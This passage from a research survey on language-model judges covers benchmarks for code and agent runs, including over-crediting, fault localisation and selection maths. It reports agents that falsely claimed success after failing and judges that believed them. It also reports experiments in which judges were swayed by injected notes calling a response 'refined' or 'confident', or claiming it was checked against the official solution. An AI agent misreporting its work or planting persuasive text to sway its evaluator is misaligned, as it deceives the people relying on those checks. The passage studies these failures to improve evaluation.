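Pointwise judging has no order effect, but it performed worse than pairwise judging in the preprint. Jiang and colleagues had ten open reasoning models separately rate each program in the code-generation pairs from 1 to 5, and counted the higher-rated program as the judge's choice. The two programs tied about half the time, with rates from 37% to 60% depending on the judge.

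QwQ-32B rated the correct program higher in 46.1% of pairs, rated the incorrect one higher in 7.3%, and gave both the same rating in the remaining 46.6%. When its ratings differed, they were right 86% of the time. Ties account for most of the gap between 46.1% and the 76.9% accuracy it reached when it saw both programs together, since breaking the ties at random would raise its accuracy to 69.4%.

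R1-Distill-Qwen-32B had a bigger problem than ties, because when it rated programs separately, it gave the incorrect one the higher rating more often (31.5% of pairs) than the correct one (21.1%). Its pairwise accuracy on the same task, when it saw both programs together, was 67.1%.

Jiang and colleagues conclude that pairwise judging suits code better, but their comparison used whole-number ratings on a five-point scale. Probability-weighted scores like those of Kwok and colleagues might avoid the ties that such ratings produce, without the need to compare every pair.

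### Comments and explanations around the code

Giving judges comments or other text along with the code changed their accuracy only slightly on average. Across twelve judges, average accuracy on code generation was 69.3% with the comments removed, 70.3% with the code and its comments, and 71.4% with the generator's entire response. Jiang and colleagues call the loss from removing comments significant, but it is about one percentage point, and two of the twelve judges did slightly better without comments. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy was highest with the code and comments, at 82.0%, and fell to 80.6% with the entire response.

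Accurate comments may help a judge follow a program, but comments can also be wrong. Jiang and colleagues added tests with misleading comments and changed variable names in the version of their paper published in July 2026 at ACL, a computational linguistics conference. All the judges were sensitive to such changes, even though renaming a variable consistently does not change what a program does.

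In *Bias in the Loop*, Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard tested a more direct influence by adding short notes about the two responses to pairs from CodeJudgeBench, without changing the code. One note, for example, called the first response "a refined revision edited for clarity and correctness" and the second an unrefined draft. Another described the first response's tone as confident and the second's as hesitant. The first response always got the favourable description, so that description accompanied the correct program in one order and the incorrect program in the other.

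| Note about the first response | Qwen3-4B, correct first | Qwen3-4B, correct second | Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, correct first | Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, correct second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no note | 67.5% | 75.4% | 61.0% | 44.3% |
| refined revision | 76.7% | 65.5% | 86.9% | 16.8% |
| confident tone | 76.4% | 66.9% | 92.6% | 8.4% |
| long and detailed | 57.6% | 80.2% | 30.4% | 72.1% |

On code generation, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B chose the response labeled "confident" about 92% of the time, whether or not its program was correct. A label for length made both judges less likely to choose the response. But Qwen2.5-Coder-3B averaged only 53% accuracy without any labels, so it had almost no judgment of its own for them to override.

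Qwen3-4B is the more informative case because it could tell the programs apart. The "refined" note raised its accuracy by 9 points in one order and lowered it by 10 in the other, leaving the average at about 71%, so a benchmark that reports only the average would not show the effect. Qwen3-4B's figures also need some caution because they appear to cover only the pairs it answered, and Zhao and colleagues report that a general-purpose Qwen judge gave a verdict in the required format on only about 44% of inputs.

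Swapping the order of the programs cancels the effect of the notes in this experiment only because the favourable note stays in first position. In a real system, a generator's confident summary stays with its own program in either order, so swapping can't correct for it. Developers can remove such text before judging, and the small average effect of comments suggests that doing so would often reduce accuracy only slightly.

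Zhao and colleagues also report results for a GPT model, with the correct response always first. Its accuracy on test-case pairs fell from 77.5% to 61.0% when the notes credited the correct response with rich formatting and trivia. However, each of the 11 notes changed the GPT judge's overall accuracy by exactly as much as it changed Qwen3-4B's, to a hundredth of a point, on all three tasks. Many of the GPT judge's scores on easy pairs are also exactly 97.50%. Two models are very unlikely to match on 33 measurements, so the GPT results should not count as evidence that the bias extends to larger commercial models until someone repeats the experiment.

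### Correctness and other qualities of code

A correct program can still be slow or insecure, and some users care about speed and security as much as correctness. In *Themis*, Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš (2026) built Themis-CodeRewardBench, a benchmark for judging code on five criteria: functional correctness, speed, memory use, readability and maintainability, and security. It has about 8,900 pairs from 13 datasets in eight languages: C, C#, C++, Go, Java, JavaScript, Python and Ruby.

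Paul and colleagues argue that earlier tests of code reward models were too narrow, because they consisted mainly of correct and buggy Python programs from a few old, elementary problem sets. Labeling code by running tests also has limits, since most real code depends on other files and libraries and doesn't run on its own. Their benchmark therefore takes some of its code pairs from single-file changes that programmers made to real projects on GitHub, choosing changes that show a preference for the new version on one of the criteria. Other pairs come from existing datasets with measured running times or human annotations. A language model wrote task descriptions for datasets that lacked them.

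The researchers tested several dozen existing reward models and found that the models had limited ability to judge code on criteria other than functional correctness. They then trained new reward models, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, on more than 350,000 code preferences covering all five criteria. The training data include which criterion applies, so the same model can prefer one program for speed and another for readability.

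Only the functional-correctness part of this benchmark is directly relevant to best-of-n selection of correct programs. An average over five criteria could rank a judge that is good at recognizing readable code above one that is better at finding bugs. The other criteria become useful when choosing among several attempts already known to be correct. Labels from unit tests are also stronger evidence than labels from programmers' rewrites, because failing a suitable test proves that a program is wrong, while a rewrite shows only that someone preferred the new version.

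### Human votes and the program's output

Users often ask for web pages, games or diagrams, which have no single correct answer to test against. *BIGCODEARENA* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2025) collected human votes on such programs. On its website, a user enters a request and gets responses from two anonymous models. The site runs both programs, and the user can try them, edit the code and vote for one response, a tie or "both bad". Over five months from February 2025, the site recorded more than 14,000 conversations with ten models.

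To build BigCodeReward, a benchmark of judges, Zhuo and colleagues kept 4,731 votes from conversations that had at least two turns and whose code had run. The judge reads all the user's requests and each model's final response, then chooses one response or a tie, which includes "both bad". Random guessing among these three options would match the vote about a third of the time, so the scores are not comparable with those on CodeJudgeBench.

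Fifteen judges were tested with and without the programs' output, such as text logs, plots or screenshots of a web page. Thirteen agreed with the votes more often when they had the output, by 1.7 to 9.2 percentage points. GPT-4o rose from 54.6% to 63.8%, and Claude 4 Sonnet from 56.7% to 62.3%. The best result was 66.2%, by Qwen2.5-VL-72B, an open model that can read images, up from 58.7% without the output. All the judges date from 2024 or 2025.

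The output helped most with diagrams, where Claude 4 Sonnet improved from 55.0% to 71.8%. This makes sense, since anyone reading only the code has to imagine how the diagram will look. The two judges that got worse were versions of InternVL3, the larger of which fell from 57.3% to 46.8%. Both improved on algorithmic problem solving but did much worse on web pages, games and diagrams, possibly because they had trouble interpreting the screenshots.

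Even with the output, the judges had less information than the voters. Users could click through a website or play a game, but Zhuo and colleagues note that their judges got only the initial screenshots, which can't show whether a button works. Votes also express preference, and two people may reasonably disagree about which of two working websites is better. A score of 66% on BigCodeReward therefore doesn't mean that the judge misidentified broken programs a third of the time.

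Zhuo and colleagues then use Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which matched 62.2% of votes when it had the output, to rank other models on 600 requests. An imperfect judge can be good enough for ranking because random errors partly cancel out over hundreds of comparisons. In best-of-n selection, however, each user gets the result of a single choice, so correct choices on other people's tasks don't make up for a wrong one.

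### Reading the code or writing tests for it

When no tests exist, a language model can write its own and keep the programs that pass. The model then does not have to predict what each program will do, but it still has to determine the right output for each input. Results on CodeJudgeBench suggest that this is difficult. Even when choosing between two tests, one of which was guaranteed to be correct, Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the correct one only 79.5% of the time. Paul and colleagues also warn that tests written by models are often fragile or wrong.

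*Benchmarking Code Verification Strategies with LLMs-as-a-judge*, a 2026 study from the machine learning conference ICLR, compares judges that predict correctness with judges that write unit tests. Both approaches struggled with harder problems. Combining test writing with "implicit verification" (the study's term) consistently did better than either approach alone, possibly because the methods make different mistakes. A test with a wrong expected output can reject a correct program that a careful reader would accept, while running a good test can expose a bug that a reader missed.

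The ICLR study also compared generating each test independently with generating tests in sequence, where the model could take its earlier tests into account. The sequential tests were more accurate and more varied. Variety matters because ten tests of the same ordinary case will all miss a bug that appears only with an empty list or a very large number.

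## Tests of whether judges can tell successful agent runs from failed ones

Much of what decides whether an agent run succeeds happens on a website, desktop or set of tools, outside the text that the agent writes. A judge can read all of a short program, but whoever builds a judge for agent runs has to choose which parts of the record to give it. The main benchmarks of these judges use web, desktop and tool-calling agents, so they test how well judges assess runs in general more than how well they assess code.

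### What a judge of a run is shown

Each step in the record of a web agent's run includes a screenshot, a text version of the page, the agent's written reason for its next action, and the action itself. The text version is often an accessibility tree, which is an outline of the page's headings, buttons and fields. The trees for a whole run are very long, so most judges get only a selection.

Lù and colleagues compared three judge designs in AgentRewardBench. Agent Eval Refine gives the judge the agent's reasons and actions at every step and the last page it reached, either as a screenshot or as a caption written by another model. In NNetNav, a language model summarizes how the page changed from step to step, and the judge rates the run from 1 to 5, with 4 or more counting as success. The researchers' own design gives the judge the goal, the agent's reasons and actions, and the last page as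 a screenshot or an accessibility tree, without using another model to write captions or summaries.

Each design leaves something out. A screenshot shows what a person would see but can miss hidden parts of the page. A tree of the page's elements doesn't show how the page looks. A caption or summary adds another model's mistakes to the judge's own. A judge that sees only the last page must rely on the agent's account of what happened earlier.

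### Expert labels for 1,302 web runs

AgentRewardBench contains 1,302 runs on 351 tasks from five benchmarks. WebArena has tasks on shops, maps, forums and software platforms, VisualWebArena adds tasks that depend on images, and AssistantBench uses the open web. WorkArena and its harder successor WorkArena++ use ServiceNow, a platform for office work. The agents ran on GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5-VL. Llama was not run on VisualWebArena because it can't read images.

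Six experts on web agents answered three yes/no questions about each run: whether the actions achieved the goal, whether the agent did anything unnecessary that could have unintended side effects, and whether it repeated a series of actions without making progress. The questions are separate, so a run that buys the requested product along with several others can count as a success with side effects. When a second expert labeled the GPT-4o agent's WebArena runs, the two experts agreed on whether a run succeeded 89.3% of the time.

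Lù and colleagues tested 12 judges on these runs. The table shows seven of them.

| Judge | Form of the evidence about the page | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | last page as a tree | 69.8% | 83.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | last page as a screenshot | 69.4% | 76.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | last page as a tree | 68.8% | 81.6% |
| Agent Eval Refine | last page as a caption | 67.7% | 71.9% |
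| Qwen2.5-VL | last page as a tree | 64.3% | 89.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | last page as a tree | 61.5% | 86.1% |
| NNetNav | summaries of every change | 52.5% | 82.4% |

No judge reached 70% precision, so more than three in ten of the runs each judge accepted had failed. But if 30% of all runs succeeded, GPT-4o's precision and recall would mean it accepted only about 15% of the failed runs.

Precision also depended heavily on the kind of task. It ranged from 54.5% to 64.8% on VisualWebArena and from 77.3% to 100% on WorkArena, which had only 18 tasks in this test. The most precise judge on one benchmark was usually not the most precise on another, so the overall ranking is a poor guide to choosing a judge for a particular kind of task.

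A judge that accepts failed runs can also distort comparisons between agents. On WebArena, the experts counted 42.3% of the GPT-4o agent's runs as successful and 33.3% of the Qwen2.5-VL agent's. The GPT-4o judge counted 50.0% and 52.6%, which reverses their order. A system that uses such a judge to choose among several agents' attempts therefore risks picking too often from an agent whose failed runs the judge often accepts. The benchmarks' own rule-based checkers made the opposite error, rejecting many runs that the experts accepted.

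### How much the view of the page matters

To see how much the last page contributes, Lù and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini the same runs with the page in four different forms.

| Last page shown as | Success: precision | Success: recall | Loops: precision | Loops: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| screenshot and tree | 62.1% | 81.7% | 92.5% | 16.8% |
| tree only | 61.5% | 86.1% | 78.6% | 46.4% |
| screenshot only | 64.5% | 78.3% | 92.3% | 18.5% |
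| neither | 60.7% | 73.9% | 78.1% | 59.1% |

Lù and colleagues conclude that extra information distracts the judge, because its precision was lower with both forms of the page than with the screenshot alone. The evidence is weak, because the difference was 2.4 points for one small model and recall was 3.4 points higher with both forms, so a measure that combines precision and recall hardly changed.

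More strikingly, the judge lost little precision when it had no view of the page. It still had the agent's reasons and actions, and apparently based most of its verdicts on them. It was best at finding loops without the page, probably because repeated actions are easy to see in the list of steps.

In all four conditions, at most 7.2% of the runs that GPT-4o mini flagged for side effects had one. If its judgments are used for selection, an agent that finishes the task but also deletes a file may look just as good as one that only finishes the task.

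### Judges that believe the agent

Lù and colleagues reviewed the GPT-4o judge's mistakes and found runs in which the judge had accepted the agent's false claim of success. In one WorkArena++ task, the user wanted a search filter that included a unique ID. The agent tried several times, failed, and then wrote that it had succeeded. The judge repeated this claim in its reasoning and marked the run as successful, although no filter was in place.

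A related mistake occurs when the agent misreads the screen and the judge believes its account. In one case, a user asked for the product in the second row and second column. The agent opened the second product in the first row but described it as the right one, and the judge accepted the description. A judge without a screenshot has little chance of noticing such an error.

Judges also overlooked parts of the instruction. One agent was asked to buy the cheapest cereal with a cartoon character on the box. It put the cereal in the cart and stopped, but the judge wrote that the agent had bought it. In the last type of error, the judge misunderstood what an action does. One agent had the travel time between two places on its screen but reported the task as impossible. The judge saw the travel time and accepted the run. A better view of the page would not have helped, because the mistake was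 in the agent's final action.

In *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026) tried to measure and reduce over-crediting, where a judge marks a failed run as successful. They used τ-bench, a simulation of customer service for shops and airlines, in which a run succeeds only if the database ends up in the right state. The judge read the conversation and the results of the agent's tool calls but couldn't query the database. An agent might, for example, politely confirm a booking that had produced an error.

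With a general, hand-written list of criteria, the judge passed 9 of 52 failed runs (17.3%). Quinn and colleagues then had a language model repeatedly rewrite the criteria to fit a set of runs with known outcomes, and on new tasks the judge passed 6 of 52 (11.5%). They describe this as roughly halving the over-crediting of failed runs, but the whole difference between the two judges comes from three runs and could easily be chance (p = 0.248 for overall agreement with the true outcomes). A single model with 7 billion parameters was both agent and judge, so these rates are weak evidence about stronger judges.

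Recent judges seem able to ignore a bare claim of success. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) took 300 pairs of ordinary responses and added a sentence to the incorrect one in each pair, claiming that its author had checked every step against the official solution. The judges had been told to disregard such claims. The sentence overturned 0.4% of GPT-5.6's correct verdicts, 1.1% of Claude Opus 5.5's and 5.0% of Claude Haiku 5.5's. For Kev-4B, a small model that rated each response separately, the figure was 25.3%.

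A false claim in an agent run is harder to dismiss because it may be spread over many steps or be the only description of a page that the judge can't see. Developers could show the judge only the agent's actions and observations, not its reasons. This would remove false claims, but also information that helps the judge follow the run. None of these experiments tested this approach.

### Desktop runs and single steps

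Desktop agents click and type in ordinary software, and their judges usually work from screenshots. *CUARewardBench* (2025), by the Youtu-Agent Team at Tencent, contains 272 runs from OSWorld, a benchmark that covers LibreOffice, Chrome, VS Code and other programs. The runs come from seven agents whose success rates on OSWorld range from 25.9% to 50.8%.

The team chose runs of fewer than 25 steps, with roughly equal numbers of successes (139) and failures (133). It excluded tasks solved by none or by at least eight of ten agent configurations, which left tasks where a judge's choice can matter.

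People labeled every run. A run counts as successful if the computer ends up in the state the user asked for and the agent hasn't caused other changes that someone would have to undo. Harmless extra clicks don't count against it. This definition is stricter than AgentRewardBench's, which records side effects separately from success.

The benchmark also has labels for 346 individual steps, 182 good and 164 bad. A step is good if it raises the probability that the agent will complete the task, and bad if it lowers it. To make the cases difficult, annotators looked for good steps that weren't obvious and bad steps that seemed reasonable. The best of seven judges was right on 67.9% of steps, compared with 52.6% for calling every step good.

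GLM-4.5V-106B, a model that reads images, was the best judge of whole runs. It was right on 82.0% of runs with one prompt and 80.1% with another. All seven judges were open models from 2025 or earlier, because the team wanted judges that others could run cheaply on a large scale.

Training on computer use did not reliably produce a better judge. GUI-OWL-32B, a version of Qwen2.5-VL-32B trained to operate computers, scored about two points lower than the original, though a gap that small on 272 runs could be chance. The decline was clearer for SE-WSM-7B, a specialized judge trained on 860 runs of 43 Chrome tasks. It accepted 20.1% of the successful runs, while its base model accepted 50.4% with the same prompt.

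The team sorted 53 of GLM's mistakes by cause. In 36% of them, GLM had the relevant facts but reasoned badly. In one case, it correctly identified that an agent had set a comma as the decimal separator but still rejected the run. Another 30% came from misreading screenshots, such as failing to detect that an agent had left the last few characters of a line without strikethrough. Other mistakes came from confusing an agent's actions or lacking information about the software, such as that Ubuntu has separate settings for enlarging text and magnifying the screen.

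One mistake was unavoidable because the user wanted an image compressed to less than 600 KB and no screenshot showed the file size. A script could have checked the size immediately. Any judge that can't see or run a coding agent's final code has the same limitation.

### Precision, recall and the number of attempts

GLM had nearly the same accuracy with two different prompts but made different kinds of errors. With the more lenient prompt, it described each screenshot and then decided whether the run had succeeded. With the stricter one, it also had to identify redundant steps, the first error and better actions, which gave it more reasons to reject a run. Recall fell from 92.8% with the lenient prompt to 77.0% with the stricter one, while precision rose from 76.8% to 82.9%. Raising a judge's acceptance threshold usually also lowers recall and raises precision, because the scores of successful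 and failed runs overlap.

The better setting for selection depends on how many attempts the system makes. The next table applies the formula for a judge with two error rates to GLM with each prompt, and to a stricter rule that accepts a run only if GLM and Qwen2.5-VL-32B both accept it using the strict prompt. It assumes that the agent succeeds on 30% of attempts and that the judges' errors are independent. The last two columns are calculations, not experimental results.

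| Judge | Recall | False positive rate | Accuracy on the benchmark | Success with 2 runs | Success with 10 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM, lenient prompt | 92.8% | 29.3% | 82.0% | 43.3% | 57.5% |
| GLM, strict prompt | 77.0% | 16.5% | 80.1% | 42.7% | 65.9% |
| GLM and Qwen must both accept | 59.0% | 6.8% | 75.7% | 41.0% | 73.9% |

Judges that are more accurate on the benchmark pick a successful run more often when choosing between two runs, but with ten runs the order reverses, and the least accurate judge picks a successful run 16 percentage points more often than the most accurate one. The system needs only one good run, so the judge can reject many others, but every failed run it accepts competes with the good ones. Even if the agent succeeded on only 5% of attempts, the order with ten runs would stay the same, with the judges picking a successful run 14%, 18% and 21% of the time,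 from most to least accurate.

These figures are probably too optimistic, since a judge's errors on runs at the same task are often not independent, but their direction is still useful. Quinn and colleagues argue that passing a failed run is worse than rejecting a successful one, because the first mistake puts a broken result into use and the second only requires a retry. The calculation supports them when a system has many attempts to choose from, but with only one or two, rejecting a good run can be just as bad.

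The Youtu-Agent Team recommends a different rule, which accepts or rejects a run only when three judge setups agree and otherwise gives no verdict. Precision was 89.8%, and 93.3% of the rejected runs had failed, but about a third of the runs got no verdict. Reliable rejections are valuable for training an agent, which also learns from failures, but they add little for selection. The rule in the table uses two judge calls per run instead of three and accepts slightly more good runs at about the same false positive rate.

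Precision is also hard to compare across benchmarks. About half the runs in *CUARewardBench* are successful, which makes high precision easier to reach. If only 30% were successful, the strict prompt's precision would drop from 82.9% to 67%, close to the best result on AgentRewardBench. The desktop judges are therefore not clearly better than the web judges, despite their higher scores.

### A retest with judges from 2026

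In late 2026, Subramanian ran newer judges on 292 of AgentRewardBench's runs, from WebArena, WorkArena and VisualWebArena. The judges received the goal, the web address and action at each step, up to 400 characters of the agent's reasoning per step, and a shortened accessibility tree of the last page, but no screenshots. Each judge gave a probability that the run had succeeded, and 0.5 or higher counted as acceptance.

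The study tested four ordinary language-model judges and 14 decision models, which return probabilities for fixed questions without writing text. Kev-4B and pplx-decider 1.2 are decision models. The last column again shows the calculated success rate when an agent that succeeds 30% of the time makes ten attempts and the system submits one of the accepted runs at random.

| Judge | Precision | Recall | AUC | Calculated success with 10 runs |
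|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, with reasoning | 89.3% | 54.3% | 0.933 | 79% |
| GPT-5.6, with reasoning | 81.1% | 65.2% | 0.918 | 76% |
| pplx-decider 1.2 | 77.4% | 70.7% | 0.921 | 74% |
| GPT-5.6, without reasoning | 77.3% | 63.0% | 0.907 | 73% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 88.9% | 34.8% | 0.874 | 69% |
| Kev-4B | 65.3% | 88.0% | 0.887 | 63% |

All four language-model judges were more precise than any judge in the 2025 test, but they also rejected a much larger share of the good runs. Their recall ranged from 34.8% to 65.2%, compared with 71.5% to 89.8% for the 2025 judges. Part of the improvement in precision therefore comes from stricter verdicts. The two tests also used different sets of runs and gave the judges different information, so comparing them doesn't show how much better judges have become at telling good runs from bad ones.

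Haiku is too strict. Its precision is almost the same as Opus's, and judging by the percentages, it accepted only 4 of 200 failed runs. But it also rejected about two thirds of the successful ones. In the calculation, it accepts none of the ten runs on 28% of tasks, so the system has to pick one at random. GPT-5.6 with reasoning has lower precision but would choose better.

AUC can be misleading too. Kev-4B's AUC is only 0.03 below that of GPT-5.6 with reasoning, but when Subramanian raised Kev's threshold until its precision matched GPT-5.6's, its recall fell to 29.3%, compared with 65.2% for GPT-5.6. The two judges order most runs about equally well, but more of the runs Kev scores highest are failures, and those runs matter most when there are many to choose from. The figures in the table also pool runs from different tasks and agents, so none of them directly measures how well a judge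 ranks runs of the same task.

Newer judges were good at detecting when agents got stuck in loops, but poor at detecting side effects. The four language models had F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, of 84–90% for loops and only 27–34% for side effects. The side-effect scores are rough because the set contains just 19 runs with side effects, but they agree with the poor results from 2025. A selection system that needs to avoid side effects should check for them in other ways, such as comparing files or records before and after a run.

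### Comparing two runs at the same task

Plan-RewardBench directly tests how well judges compare runs at the same task. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Agents via Planning*, built it from 1,171 pairs of runs by text-based agents that call tools. The runs in each pair have the same user request and available tools, and differ only in the agent's behaviour.

The pairs fall into four categories. In complex planning, the agent has to coordinate several steps and respect the user's constraints. In error recovery, it has to recover after a tool fails or returns nothing. In the category on irrelevant or unavailable tools, it should recognize that its tools won't help and not pretend that it used them. In the safety category, it should properly refuse harmful requests.

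About 70% of the runs are unaltered attempts by various models. The researchers added mistakes to the rest, for example by dropping a constraint or repeating a failed call. Some altered runs differ from a good one in only a few sentences, so a judge can't reject them for being short or badly formatted.

Most of the labels come from language models. Three models scored each run from 1 to 5 using criteria for its category, and another check compared the two runs in each pair directly. Two people also compared a sample of 291 pairs and mostly agreed with each other, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect) between 0.71 and 0.86. This shows that people can apply the criteria consistently, but it doesn't measure how often they agreed with the models' labels. Sometimes both runs in a pair succeed, and the rejected one may only have wasted some tool calls.

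Wang and colleagues showed each pair to the pairwise judges in both orders and averaged the results. The table lists five of the 21 judges, with the number of pairs in brackets.

| Judge | Hard planning over several turns (73) | Error recovery (361) | Safety refusal (51) | Irrelevant tools (275) | Average of all seven groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Plus | 68.8% | 73.8% | 55.9% | 63.7% | 70.0% |
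| Inf-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 65.0% | 69.8% | 58.5% | 66.9% | 69.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 47.5% | 67.3% | 78.4% | 75.6% | 69.1% |
| GPT-5 | 45.8% | 69.4% | 84.8% | 69.7% | 68.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 60.2% | 68.7% | 57.4% | 60.3% | 67.4% |

Judges' accuracy varied widely by task, which the averages don't show. GPT-5 was the best judge of safety refusals but did no better than guessing on hard multi-turn planning. Qwen-Plus had the highest average but was barely better than guessing on safety. Qwen3-4B, a very small model, came within about a point of GPT-5 overall. The average also gives the 51 safety pairs as much weight as the 361 error-recovery pairs, so the ranking depends partly on how Wang and colleagues grouped the tasks. A developer choosing a judge would do better to compare scores on the type of task closest to the intended use.

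Judges make several common mistakes by crediting visible effort. When tools were irrelevant, judges often preferred an agent that called them to one that answered directly. They rewarded agents for trying again after an error, even when the agent repeated the failed call unchanged. In planning tasks, they sometimes accepted a run that completed the user's original request even though the user had since changed it. An agent trained or selected by such a judge could learn to make pointless tool calls.

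### Longer runs

Judges on Plan-RewardBench did about equally well on inputs of up to roughly 4,000 tokens. Accuracy fell sharply beyond 32,000 tokens, where several judges did worse than guessing. It fell most steeply for judges that read both runs at once, and more gradually for reward models that read one run at a time.

The collapse for the longest pairs calls for some caution because there are probably very few of them. The longest single run in the benchmark has fewer than 30,000 tokens, and the average is below 7,000 in every group, so only two unusually long runs can exceed 32,000 tokens together. Long runs also tend to come from harder tasks, so length may not be the only reason for the errors.

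Results on other long material suggest that length alone doesn't have to make a strong judge much less accurate. Subramanian also used LongRewardBench, in which judges compare two responses to a long input. Kev-4B's accuracy fell from 78.0% at 4,000 tokens to 59.3% at 8,000, while GPT-5.6 without reasoning scored 83.1% at 4,000 and 80.5% at 32,000. Those inputs aren't agent runs, though, where a single failed command may be buried among dozens of successful ones.

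On CodeJudgeBench, judges were more accurate when they saw two programs together (pairwise) than when they scored each one separately (pointwise). But pairwise judging also doubles the input, and a long agent run may already be too long for the judge to use well. Scoring runs separately or shortening each one before the comparison reduces the input, but a shortened run may no longer contain the step that went wrong.

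## Tests of whether critics can find the faulty step

A judge can correctly mark an agent run as failed but identify the wrong step as the cause. In best-of-n selection this does no immediate harm, because the system uses only the verdict. But if the generator revises its attempt using the judge's explanation, a wrong explanation can lead it to change something that was correct.

Some systems also use a judge during a run to choose the next action or abandon a path that is going badly. The judge has to recognize a mistake from the step itself because there is no final result yet. *Web-Shepherd* (Kim, Chae and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of booking a flight, where an agent can't buy eight non-refundable tickets and then have a judge pick the best one.

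### One early mistake, judged in three ways

In a made-up example, a user complains that a shop's sales report leaves out the last order. The shop's code contains the current report program and an old, unused copy.

| Step | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| 1 | searches for the report code and finds both files |
| 2 | opens the old copy and decides to fix the problem there |
| 3 | corrects a loop that stops one order too early |
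| 4 | writes a test for the old copy |
| 5 | runs the test, which passes |
| 6 | tells the user that the report is fixed |

A judge of the whole run should mark it as failed, because the real report still leaves out the last order. A judge of single steps should score step 2 lower than opening the current file, so that a search could switch to that file before the agent wastes four more steps. Steps 3 and 5 look fine on their own, since the loop was wrong and the test does pass. A good critic giving written feedback would say that the agent edited a file the shop doesn't use and should make the same change in the current one.

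Another critic might reject the run because "the loop in step 3 still stops too early". Rejecting the run is right, so a benchmark that scores only verdicts would give this critic full marks. But the loop is correct, and an agent that followed the critic's advice would break it without fixing the report.

The example also shows why the faulty step can be hard to define. If the agent had tested the current report at step 4, it would have noticed the problem and could have recovered. Correcting either step 2 or step 4 might therefore have led to a successful run.

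### Naming the decisive mistake

The best-known test of fault location is Who&When, which Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* It contains 184 failed runs by teams of agents working on questions that require web searches, files and other tools. An algorithm assembled 126 of the 127 teams, and their runs have at most ten steps. The other team, Magentic-One, was built by hand, and its runs have up to 130 steps.

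A mistake is decisive if replacing it with a correct action, and continuing correctly from there, would turn failure into success. If several mistakes qualify, the earliest counts, which would be step 2 in the example above. Three experts read the logs and named the responsible agent, the step and the reason, which took them about 84 hours in total. They were unsure about 15–30% of their labels and settled those by discussion.

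In Who&When, the judge is told that every run failed, so the benchmark tests whether it can locate the fault but not whether it can recognize a failed run. Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-4o with three methods: reading the whole log at once, reading one step at a time and stopping at the first mistake it found, and repeatedly choosing the half of the log it judged to contain the mistake. Reading the whole log worked best for naming the agent at fault (53.5% accuracy on average), and reading step by step worked best for naming the exact step (14.2%).

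The table compares two of these methods with newer models that Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*. The GPT-4o figures are for a judge that was not given the right answer to the team's question.

| Judge | Short runs: agent | Short runs: exact step | Long runs: agent | Long runs: exact step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
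| Random guessing | 29.1% | 19.1% | 12.0% | 4.2% |
| GPT-4o, whole log | 51.1% | 13.5% | 53.4% | 3.5% |
| GPT-4o, step by step | 26.0% | 15.3% | 32.8% | 8.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57.1% | 42.9% | 67.9% | 28.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9% | 50.8% | 57.1% | 25.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65.1% | 52.4% | 67.9% | 35.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.9% | 46.0% | 78.6% | 39.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.7% | 50.8% | 82.1% | 35.7% |

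GPT-4o did worse than random guessing at finding the exact faulty step in short runs. The 2026 models do much better, but even the best misses the step in about half the short runs and three fifths of the long ones. Small differences between these models mean little because the percentages appear to come from only 63 short runs and 28 long ones. For example, Opus 4.8 found the step in just one more long run than Opus 5.

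Having the right answer to the team's question also raised GPT-4o's step-by-step accuracy on short runs from 15.3% to 25.5%. Developers debugging an agent on old test questions have that answer, but a system choosing among attempts at a new task doesn't.

### Near misses and better methods

Judges often name a step close to the faulty one. In *DeFA*, Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested three recent models, GLM-5.2, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max, on all of Who&When. When the models read the whole log at once, they found the exact step in 15–18% of runs but came within one step of it in 46–47%.

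Naming a step near the faulty one may be good enough for a person who will read the surrounding steps. It's less useful to a search that restarts from the named step, because if the judge is one step late, the mistake stays in the run. Wide tolerances also inflate judges' scores on short runs. In a ten-step run, a margin of three steps on either side can cover seven of the ten.

How the models are asked affects their accuracy much more than which of these three models is used. Repeatedly halving the log raised their exact accuracy to 31–38%, and DeFA, a more elaborate method, raised it to 49–53%. In DeFA, the model records which steps use information from which earlier steps, lists suspicious steps, and traces where each error came from and what it affected. It then considers whether correcting a suspicious step would have made the run succeed.

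One Who&When run shows why it helps to trace a wrong answer back to its source. The agents had to count the films that appear in both of two top-ten rankings. One agent retrieved the ranking tables, but at step 16 another left *Demon Slayer* out of its comparison, although the table listed it. As a result, the answer given at step 19 was five instead of six. A judge that looks only for the wrong number will blame step 19 and miss the earlier error.

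Results on coding runs are lower than DeFA's. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) tested six leading models from earlier in the year. On software engineering runs, GPT-5.5 named the exact faulty step 21.9% of the time and came within three steps 48.7% of the time. Among the open models, DeepSeek V4 Pro found the exact step in 17.9% of runs and Qwen 3.5-397B in 19.1%. Accuracy fell as runs got longer.

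Finding the exact faulty step is also most useful in long coding runs, because there are so many steps to search. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) includes 86 hand-labeled failures on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of coding tasks, averaging about 120 steps each. Across these and 400 customer-service runs, the critical mistake often came in the middle or later. A search that abandons bad runs would then save less work than in the sales report example, where the mistake came at step 2.

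### Mistakes added on purpose

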